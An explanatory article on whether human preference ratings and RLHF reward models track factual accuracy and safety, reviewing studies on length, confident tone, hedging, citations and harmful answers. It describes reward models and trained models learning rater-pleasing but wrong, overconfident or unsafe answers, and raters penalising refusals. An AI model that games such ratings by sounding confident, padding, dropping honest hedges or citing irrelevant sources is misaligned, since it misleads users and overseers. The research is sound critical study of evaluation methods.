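# Whether human preference ratings capture factual accuracy and safety in language models

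## What does a preference rating record?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer almost any request in fluent prose. Most requests have no answer key, so developers and researchers ask people to judge the answers. A person might pick the better of two answers to the same request, score a single answer, or click thumbs up or thumbs down. Each of these is a preference rating, a person's judgement of how good an answer is overall. Companies use these ratings to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

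Preference ratings are practical because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But a rater can prefer an answer without knowing whether it is true or whether acting on it would hurt someone.

### One question, two answers

Take an invented case. Someone asks a chatbot how to make chilli with dried red kidney beans in a slow cooker.

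Answer A opens with "Great choice!" and runs to five paragraphs, with quantities, a spice list, advice on toppings and a note on freezing. The method is to soak the beans overnight, rinse them and put them straight into the pot, where "eight hours on low will leave them tender and perfectly safe."

Answer B is two sentences long: "Boil the soaked beans hard for 30 minutes first, because the low setting may not get hot enough to destroy the toxin in raw kidney beans. Then add them to the pot with your tomatoes, meat and spices."

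Answer A is wrong on one point, and undercooked red kidney beans can cause violent vomiting. The rest of it is correct and useful.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and picks one. Some interfaces allow a tie, and some ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no middle option. Developers often reduce these grades to A or B before training on them.

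A rater can also score each answer separately, say from 1 to 5. Someone who wanted a full recipe might give A a 5 and B a 3.

Thumbs feedback usually comes from ordinary users, who see a single answer with nothing to compare it to. OpenAI's account of a 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users describes using thumbs totals to test new models and thumbs data as an extra training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another company's model, trained to predict an even narrower signal, one-click "Love" reactions. It includes a warning that the model's score, used alone, would mainly track positive tone. A user who likes answer A will also probably click before eating the chilli, and so before seeing how the advice turns out.

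All of these formats record which answer a rater preferred, but not why. A vote for A might come from someone who believed the eight hours were enough, or from someone who liked the spice list and never read that far. A vote for B might come from a food scientist or from someone who hates long answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a real example from PRISM, a public collection of ratings from late 2023. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a current source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more careful, and one vote cannot show which of these qualities led to the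 choice.

A rater's choice also depends on which other answers were shown. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Raters would very likely choose answer A over a flat refusal.

Raters' stated priorities are a poor guide to the unrecorded reasons for their ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 people. Beforehand, the participants had put the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average. But of the text features measured, length had the strongest tie to the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals got about 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. That may be partly fair, since a longer answer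 has room for more facts, but it means that a rating records *perceived* accuracy. This might differ from actual accuracy because, as *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) notes, fluency is easier to see than a claim is to check.

### From votes to scores

To compare many models, evaluators usually turn a pile of pairwise votes into one number per model, using a formula from 1952 called the Bradley-Terry model. Each model gets a score *s*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their scores:

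$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_A - s_B))}$$

Suppose A's score is 0.5 higher than B's. Then exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and 1/(1 + 0.61) is about 0.62, so the formula predicts that A will win 62% of votes. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Evaluators start from the votes and search for the scores that make those votes most probable.

Only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores carry information. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can never establish an absolute level. No score therefore means "accurate enough". Two models that constantly invent facts will split the votes 50–50 if they please raters equally, and so will two models that never invent anything.

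The formula also simplifies how people choose by assuming that only score differences matter and that preferences are transitive (if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A tends to beat C). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists both assumptions and notes that real preferences violate them. For example, raters might favour A over B for its detail, B over C for its accuracy and C over A for its brevity, a cycle that no set of three scores can reproduce.

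### From votes to training

The same formula is at the heart of RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. About 40 contractors, called labellers, supplied the human judgements. The procedure went like this:

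1. Labellers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on those pairs. A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer, in place of text.
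4. The language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

Step 3 turns votes into a scoring rule. For each pair, the training program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between the reward model's two scores into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's choice. If the preferred answer scores 0.5 higher than the other, the loss is 0.47. If it scores 0.5 lower, the loss is 0.97. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss over many thousands of pairs.

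None of these four steps requires anyone to look up kidney beans. If the labeller knows about the toxin and picks answer B, that knowledge enters the data only as a vote for B. If the labeller picks A, training pushes the reward model to favour whatever sets A apart, including its length, confidence and mistake. The ratings are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time.

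### Informativeness, factual accuracy and safety

"Good overall" combines several properties, including informativeness, factual accuracy and safety. Informativeness is how much relevant content an answer gives, whether or not the content is true. Factual accuracy is whether the answer's claims are true, judged by evidence rather than the rater's impression. An answer is a safety failure if it could harm the user or someone else when believed or acted on, and safe otherwise.

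An answer can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. Here are three more invented replies to the chilli question:

| Reply | Informative | Accurate | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soak the beans, then give them eight hours on low. No boiling needed." | Yes | No | No |
| "Plenty of people have eaten slow-cooked kidney beans and felt fine." | No | Yes | No |
| "Chilli con carne was invented in Norway in 1950." | No | No | Yes |

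The reply about plenty of people makes only one claim, which is true, but a cook who took it as reassurance could still get ill.

Evaluators have distinguished truthfulness from informativeness for years. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test with questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so the test measures informativeness separately. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) illustrate the same distinction with two answers to the question of what happens if you smash a mirror. "7 years of bad luck" is informative but false, while "I am not sure" is truthful but uninformative.

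A model's answers can be true far more often than they are both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues told a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. On TruthfulQA, 93% of its answers then counted as true, but only 19% were both true and informative.

An answer can also be helpful and accurate but unsafe. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store, it suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. That answer is informative, and nothing in it is obviously false. Safety is also the hardest of the three to label, because harm depends on what someone does with the answer. The researchers at first had labellers mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much guesswork. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated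 a protected group.

### Three claims under one phrase

People who say that preferences "capture" accuracy may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

People who say preference ratings capture accuracy may mean that a rater casting a single vote picks the more accurate answer. To test this, a researcher fact-checks both answers in each pair and counts how often raters chose the more accurate one. On the chilli question, the claim holds if raters pick B, the more accurate answer.

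They may mean that a ranking built from many votes puts the more accurate model higher, which is the claim public leaderboards depend on. This can be true even when single votes are unreliable. If raters pick the more accurate model's answer only 55% of the time, the standard error over 10,000 independent votes is half a percentage point, so that model almost always ranks higher. But this works only if the raters' mistakes don't lean too far towards one side. If the less accurate model writes longer answers, and length wins enough votes to outweigh its errors, collecting more votes only makes the wrong order look more certain.

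They may also mean that training on votes makes a model more accurate. Testing this requires fact-checking the same model before and after that training. The result depends on what the reward model learned from the votes and on how strongly the training optimizes for its scores. Even if raters are right most of the time, the trained model could still learn to give the kinds of wrong answers they prefer. A model could also become more accurate for reasons unrelated to the votes, such as the written demonstrations in step 1.

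### How InstructGPT kept the measures apart

Researchers already distinguished preference from truth when RLHF for general-purpose assistants was new. In early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used labeller preference as their main metric and measured truthfulness and toxicity separately.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 1.7. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

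Truthfulness had two measures. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain nothing absent from the source text, labellers marked whether the model had made something up. InstructGPT did so in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The other measure was TruthfulQA, where the gain depended heavily on size and on details of the training. These are the automatically graded results, in per cent:

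| Model | 1.3B: true | 1.3B: true and informative | 175B: true | 175B: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31 | 19 | 28 | 25 |
| Trained on demonstrations only | 32 | 27 | 52 | 27 |
| RLHF | 55 | 52 | 76 | 75 |
| InstructGPT (RLHF with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in) | 30 | 29 | 71 | 69 |

At the largest size, the results favour preference training. Demonstrations alone made the model more truthful mostly by making it say less, and the share of answers that were both true and informative jumped only after RLHF. At the smallest size, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was about as truthful as both GPT-3 of the same size and the largest GPT-3, although labellers preferred it to the latter. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF made little difference to labellers' preferences, but at this size it came with a 25-point drop in truthfulness. The comparison is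 imperfect, since labellers judged answers to customers' prompts and TruthfulQA has its own questions, but anyone looking only at the preference results would have missed the drop.

The researchers measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings, many of them nasty, that a model has to continue. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be offensive InstructGPT was the more toxic of the two. Labellers also rated a sample of continuations. The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic and also the least preferred, so the preference ranking could not substitute for a toxicity ranking. This does not mean that labellers liked toxicity, since Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model wrote very short or broken continuations.

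The evaluation provided little information about rarer harms. A footnote in OpenAI's own summary, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), reports no significant improvement over GPT-3 on sexual content, violent content, denigration or encouragement of abuse, because both models produced these at equally low rates on customers' prompts.

The labellers' instructions also changed between training and testing. When producing the training data, labellers had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless an answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. A labeller who knew about the beans could therefore have picked answer A for its full recipe under the training rules, but should have picked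 B under the evaluation rules.

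## Do overall ratings reward informative and accurate answers?

Overall ratings reward informative answers strongly and accurate answers weakly. Raters take many points off for refusing a reasonable request but few for saying something false.

A rater may prefer an answer that contains a false claim because they didn't notice the error, or because they noticed it and decided that the answer's other merits outweighed it. Either reason could explain a vote for answer A, the chilli recipe.

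The chance that an error costs an answer a vote it would otherwise have won is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{vote lost}) = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{vote lost} \mid \text{noticed})$$

If raters notice 40% of errors and change their vote over half of those, an error loses the answer 20% of the votes it would otherwise have won. Noticing an error takes knowledge, time or sources. How much weight raters then give it depends on what they want and what their instructions tell them to value. Helping raters notice more errors may not make them give errors more weight, or vice versa, so it matters which of the two an experiment has measured.

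### What lowers a rating

Hosking and colleagues tested directly how much each kind of error lowers a text's overall rating. They collected 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions or how-to instructions. Four models from 2023 (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Cohere's Command) wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written examples from the source datasets.

One group of crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each answer contained any of ten errors:

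- a factual error
- inconsistency with the request, such as changing a fact from the article to be summarised
- self-contradiction
- refusal of a reasonable request
- irrelevant content
- repetition
- a broken formatting or length requirement
- acting like a person, or offering something a chatbot cannot do
- a grammar or spelling mistake
- harmful or offensive content

The researchers used separate groups because they wanted to know how people rate when nobody has pointed them towards errors. Someone who has just ticked "factual error" will probably lower the overall score too.

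They then looked for the weights that best predicted one group's scores from the other group's marks:

$$\text{score} \approx b - w_1 e_1 - w_2 e_2 - \dots - w_{10} e_{10}$$

Each *e* is 1 if the answer was marked for that error and 0 if not, and each *w* is the number of points the error takes off the rating. The method, Lasso regression, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes an error's weight to exactly zero if that error adds little to the prediction.

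Six of the ten error types kept a weight above zero. Refusal had by far the most influence, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less. The error types with no weight were the rarest, found in under 1% of answers. Harmful content was among them, so this experiment cannot show how raters treat harm.

The small weight for factual errors could mean that the people giving overall scores missed the errors, or that they saw them and cared more about other things. The weight may also somewhat understate how much raters care about factual errors, because a regression tends to understate the importance of anything that is labelled unreliably. Workers who marked the same answers agreed well on refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on factual errors (0.64).

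As an attention check, the researchers occasionally showed workers an answer that the same model had written for a different request. These misplaced answers were irrelevant, but their facts were as true as before, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. They were paying attention, since they correctly gave over 97% of the misplaced answers the lower rating of the pair. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a person's first impression of an answer affects every later judgement of it. If so, raters may well also miss real errors in answers that make a good first impression.

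### Confident answers hide their errors

The second experiment tested how a confident tone affects raters' impressions. Hosking and colleagues gave the models an extra instruction that raters never saw. It asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, a cautious and uncertain one written "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", complex language, or simple language. This produced 1,500 new answers, with Llama 2 13B Chat replacing the human-written texts. Three separate groups rated overall quality, errors, and tone.

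Instructions can change how many errors a model really makes, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each side found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
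| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

When answers were written with no extra instruction, crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many faulty ones as the researchers did. They reported about an eleventh as many for assertive answers and more than half as many for cautious answers. As a result, crowdworkers rated the assertive answers most accurate and the cautious ones least accurate, the opposite of what the researchers found.

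The crowdworkers marking errors missed most of those the researchers found, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They did not have to weigh accuracy against anything else, so this result reflects how well they noticed errors.

The researchers' own figures are rough. Their 300 answers are spread over five instructions, about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their annotations as useful estimates but not unbiased. Both problems are far too small to explain an elevenfold gap.

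Overall quality scores correlated positively with perceived assertiveness (0.68) and less strongly with complexity (0.53). The correlation with assertiveness could arise because a confident tone raises scores or because good answers sound more confident. The cautious instruction produced the lowest-rated answers, although the researchers found the fewest factual errors in them.

Raters had some reason to dislike the cautious answers. Asked how to make sloe gin, a cautious Command 52B replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how regular gin is made, which a rater could fairly mark down for not answering the question. Refusals also rose from 3.5% to 24%. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so part of their accuracy came from making fewer claims that could be wrong.

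Many errors are also short. In answer A, the dangerous part is a few words in five paragraphs. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts marked the exact text that was wrong in long answers, and about 42% of the factual errors they marked were phrases rather than whole sentences.

### When other merits outweigh an error

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted factual errors in answers, so they knew which answers were wrong. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the number and seriousness of the errors, and the quality of the English, and corrected the results by hand. The worst answers contained obvious errors, such as a reply on coping with stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

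The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 better-qualified raters whom the researchers call experts, and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the subjects. Each judge saw two answers and picked the better one or declared a tie.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. These work like Bradley-Terry scores, except that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Converted back into expected shares of the vote, with a tie counting as half, their ratings imply the following for a correct answer against a long one with several major errors:

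| Judges | Correct answer is equally long | Correct answer is half as long |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 42% |
| Experts | 83% | 69% |
| Claude-1 | 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 79% |

When the two answers were the same length, every group favoured the correct one, though crowdworkers did so only slightly. When the correct answer was about 50 words long and the faulty one about 100, crowdworkers favoured the faulty one. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their percentages are less certain than those of the other groups.

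Some crowdworkers voted for answers with errors they could have spotted without looking anything up, such as recommending ten cups of coffee as a cure for stress. They either read the answers too quickly or didn't much mind the errors, and the votes can't show which. GPT-4's judgements are more revealing because it wrote out its reasons. It sometimes pointed out the errors in a long answer and still preferred that answer to the short correct one.

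Wu and Aji then asked the judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4's judgements improved significantly, especially on accuracy, but the crowdworkers' did not. Rating accuracy separately stops detail and length from making up for an error, but it can't help a judge who hasn't noticed the error. So GPT-4's main problem was probably that it gave errors too little weight, while the crowdworkers' was that they missed them.

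Errors people meet in ordinary use may be less absurd than Floga, and people may care more about the answers to their own questions. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and pick the better reply. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model of late 2023, scored both replies on 29 properties, including friendliness, length and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. A regression estimated how much each property affects a reply's chance of winning when the other properties are equal.

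The reply with fewer severe errors had a 62.9% chance of winning. The chance was 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0% for minor ones, which is no better than chance. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it preferred the reply with fewer severe errors 76.2% of the time.

That last comparison makes GPT-4-Turbo look better than it should, because the same model labeled the errors. Any mistake it failed to detect was missing from the labels and had no effect on its votes. The labels were otherwise fairly good, and the researchers agreed with 85% of the errors they checked.

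What people wanted also depended on the type of question. On questions of knowledge, voters favoured freedom from severe errors most out of 29 properties. On requests for advice, such as the chilli question, the top three were rich information, length and good formatting, and freedom from minor errors was among the bottom three.

### Programmers who could check

Crowdworkers have little reason to check answers, and visitors to a website may not know how. Programmers can check code more easily because they can run it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They first checked 517 ChatGPT answers against the accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials, which took about 216 hours. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and unnecessary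 text in 77%.

Then they gave 12 people with programming experience up to eight questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a human. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. The participants had 20 minutes and could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant completed about five questions, for a total of 56 rated pairs.

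Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time. They also rated human answers higher for correctness, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21. So in this setting, participants generally preferred the more accurate source. But they did not notice that 39% of the wrong answers were wrong, even though they had a search engine and a code editor.

When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But ChatGPT was wrong on most of the questions, so participants choosing without regard for correctness would have picked a wrong answer about 62% of the time. The 77% is also based on only about twenty choices.

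The interviews suggest that participants overlooked errors. Ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, so few can have knowingly sacrificed it. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe wrong answers. They tended to miss errors that could only be found by running the code or reading long documentation. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference, though a study of 12 people could easily fail to detect one.

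Models now write much better code than the ChatGPT of 2023, so the 52% error rate is out of date. People's reactions to plausible wrong answers have probably changed less. Raters who see fewer errors may also become less likely to look for them.

### The price of "I'm not sure"

A model can warn readers about an uncertain claim by saying "I think" or "I'm not certain". This is useful only if raters don't mark down such warnings so heavily that models learn to leave them out.

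Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four public datasets used to train a reward model. Uncertain wording appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts with uncertain wording won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with expressions such as "I'm certain". Plain texts also beat texts that expressed certainty, so the datasets show a bias against uncertainty but not a preference for emphatic certainty.

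These counts don't show whether the uncertain texts deserved to be rated lower. Zhou and colleagues also asked nine models multiple-choice questions, and answers with uncertain wording were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with confident wording. If the same pattern held in the training datasets, raters who marked down uncertain texts were partly marking down wrong ones.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed this ambiguity by keeping the answer the same and changing only the wording. They tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard ranking of reward models. Each scored answers in a direct form ("The answer is...") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). If *r* is the score, a sensible reward model that knows the subject should rank the four possibilities like this:

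$$r(\text{right, direct}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

A confident wrong answer should rank lowest because it gives the reader no warning, but all five models significantly preferred it to the hedged wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

Reward models are trained to predict human ratings, so their penalty for hedging is indirect evidence about people. This bias has outlasted others. Several newer reward models penalise long answers, after their developers selected training data to remove the preference for length, but they still penalise hedging too.

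Human votes show the same pattern, with some exceptions. The Chatbot Arena visitors studied by Li and colleagues clearly disliked replies that admitted a limitation. But *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that human raters were slightly less likely to choose answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility or "embracing uncertainty", while three recent LLM judges tended to prefer such answers. This feature reflects an answer's outlook more than doubt about a fact, so the result qualifies the other findings without contradicting them.

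Penalising honest doubt can harm users, and Zhou and colleagues measured that harm in a trivia game. Players saw answers about obscure capital cities from an AI agent called Marvin and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. Relying on an answer earned a point if it was right and lost a point if it was wrong. When Marvin sounded sure only if it was right, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. Another group saw Marvin give five confident wrong answers early in the game. Those players averaged 76% in the early rounds and only 86% later, after Marvin had become reliable again.

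In a separate test, players relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. An answer with no hedge comes across as confident. A rating process that strips out hedges therefore makes every claim sound equally certain, and readers without specialist knowledge lose one of the few clues they have about which claims to trust.

### Do citations win votes when they support nothing?

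Chatbots that search the web add links to their answers. In principle, readers can open these links and notice errors more easily, but a link can also serve only to make an answer look better.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat to 1,450 varied queries. On average, the linked pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the links supported the sentence they were attached to. One answer said the James Webb telescope took the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it linked to said only that the telescope had confirmed its first exoplanet.

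The checkers also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed. Perceived usefulness and the accuracy of the links had an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.96). If that figure compares the averages of the four search engines, as its size suggests, it rests on only four data points. The researchers also offer a possible explanation: some engines copied sentences straight from web pages, which made their links accurate but their answers less relevant. In that case, the low ratings would reflect a dislike of the copying rather than of accurate links.

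For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public site for seven weeks that year where people compared two search-equipped chatbots, and collected about 12,650 votes. Longer answers and answers with more links won more often. For around 800 conversations, they then used a language model to check whether each linked page supported the claim beside it, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

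The researchers added these counts to a Bradley-Terry model to estimate each kind of link's effect on the odds of winning. Voters rewarded irrelevant links about as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. In an otherwise even contest, a lead of one unit on the study's standardised scale for either kind would raise the chance of winning to about 57%. Links that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

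These are correlations, and voters may have preferred answers with many links, relevant or not, because those answers were also fuller. An experiment that replaced relevant links with irrelevant ones in otherwise identical answers would settle the question. The most natural explanation for the near-equal coefficients is still that few voters opened the links, in which case the irrelevant links were errors that most voters didn't notice.

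A second experiment on the same platform is more favourable to preference ratings. Miroyan and colleagues had people compare answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental with and without web search, this time with the links hidden. Across 544 comparisons, the two versions did about equally well, but voters significantly preferred the version with search on requests to look up a fact. So people could favour the better-informed answer without seeing any links. The study did not check which answers were true, and the researchers note that searched answers usually contained more precise dates, names and statistics. Voters may have responded to the precision itself, which a model can also invent.

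### What helps raters notice errors

The crowdworkers who marked errors for Hosking and colleagues missed most of them even though they were instructed to check, so instructions alone are not enough. Pay and time may explain part of this. The workers got 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes reading two answers and checking both for every error on the list.

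The programmers caught 61% of the wrong answers, with about four minutes per pair and the ability to run code. This rate can't be fairly compared with the crowdworkers' results because the tasks, answers and people all differed. Kabir and colleagues had no group working without a search engine or code editor, so we don't know how much the tools helped. The participants asked for links to official documentation and a way to run code inside the answer.

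Choosing better raters has a measurable effect. In Wu and Aji's study, raters compared short correct answers with long, badly wrong ones. The correct answers' share of the vote was 27 percentage points higher among more educated raters than among crowdworkers given the same instructions. The more educated raters spent about two minutes on each comparison. The questions needed no special knowledge, so the gain probably came from closer reading. The evidence from clinicians' ratings on whether professional knowledge helps is more mixed.

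Giving raters a checklist of errors also changes their overall ratings. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, some people marked errors before giving an overall score. For almost every type of error, their scores followed the marked errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. This is partly because people were scoring consistently with the errors they had just marked. But raters also learn from the list which faults to care about, so it may help them give more weight to errors they would have noticed anyway, as well as notice errors they would have missed. The resulting scores, however, no longer show what people prefer without a checklist.

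Narrowing the task to one claim at a time seems to help too. For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of judgements from non-experts on whether public statements were true. Their verdicts often matched those of professional fact-checkers and improved over time. Politicians' statements differ from chatbot answers, but the result suggests ordinary people can judge truth reasonably well when that is all they have to do. Claim-by-claim checks of model answers build on the same idea.

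Written explanations are a riskier aid. A model can point out a possible error to a rater and explain what is wrong, but the rater needs to check the explanation too. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Si and others (2023) in which people relied too heavily on model-written explanations that were convincing but wrong. Similarly, the programmers said in their interviews that clear reasoning was the most common reason they had trusted a wrong answer.

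## Do preference ratings register harm?

Severe harm is so rare in ordinary use that a win rate barely reflects it. When one answer is clearly more harmful than the other, the votes depend on who the raters are and what the researchers asked them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena tend to vote for the more harmful answer, while raters in several other datasets tend to vote against it.

### Rare failures barely move a win rate

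Suppose a severe failure occurs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, a rate from an analysis of real chatbot use that the next section describes. If an evaluator reads *n* conversations picked at random, the chance that none of them contains the failure is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1 - 0.00076)^n$$

For 1,000 conversations this comes to 47%, so the evaluator has almost an even chance of finding nothing. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3,940 conversations. (A quick way to get close to this number is to divide 3 by the failure rate.)

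Votes are a much weaker instrument than reading. Imagine two models that are equally good, except that model B has this failure and model A never does. Imagine also that raters always notice the failure and always vote against it. They split all their other votes evenly, so A's win rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.99924 + 1 \times 0.00076 = 0.50038$$

A leads by 0.038 percentage points. Evaluators would need about 6.7 million votes to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of that lead. Even if B failed ten times as often, they would need about 66,000. If B had a friendlier tone that won it one extra vote in a hundred, that gain would be about 26 times as large as the votes it lost by failing at the original rate.

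Harmful content was also too rare for Hosking and colleagues to measure how it affects ratings. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at pairs of answers in which one is more harmful than the other.

### Arena voters often prefer the more harmful answer

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, did this with 10,000 English-language comparisons from Chatbot Arena, collected in mid-2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, read each pair and judged which answer showed more of each of 40 traits, such as "is more verbose" or "contains less harmful information". It could also say that a trait did not apply. The researchers then measured how strongly votes went with each trait:

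$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times r$$

*r* is the share of pairs in which the trait separates the two answers, and *a* is the share of those pairs in which voters chose the answer with the trait. Strength, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.16 for longer answers and −0.02 for less harmful ones.

The strength of −0.02 is small mainly because *r* is small, rather than because voters were indifferent to harm. The two answers differed in harm in only 6% of pairs, and in those pairs voters chose the less harmful answer about a third of the time.

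The same analysis covered PRISM and MultiPref, a dataset in which both experts and non-experts rated each pair. Converting the published figures into shares of the vote gives:

| Answer that... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| contained less harmful information | 34% | 67% | 69% |
| refused to answer | 13% | 59% | 34% |
| was more offensive | 87% | 15% | 29% |

Ordinary preference ratings can favour the less harmful answer, and did so about two-thirds of the time in two of the three datasets. PRISM participants leaned towards less harmful answers even though they disliked refusals. The 87% figure for offensive answers is less reliable than the others because only 70 of the 10,000 arena pairs differed in offensiveness.

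The harm labels also need some caution, because Findeis and colleagues compared the AI labels with their own judgements for ten traits, which included refusals but not harm. A refusal is usually less useful than the answer next to it, so an arena visitor who votes for the more harmful answer may be choosing it because it did what they asked.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. Its method finds traits in the data instead of starting from a list. It converts both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model puts each feature into words based on pairs where that feature is strong. Finally, a regression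 estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is equal.

The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. In the remaining arena votes, refusing the request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When the researchers read the pairs where this feature was strongest, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with answers containing unsafe content, and voters had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe answer.

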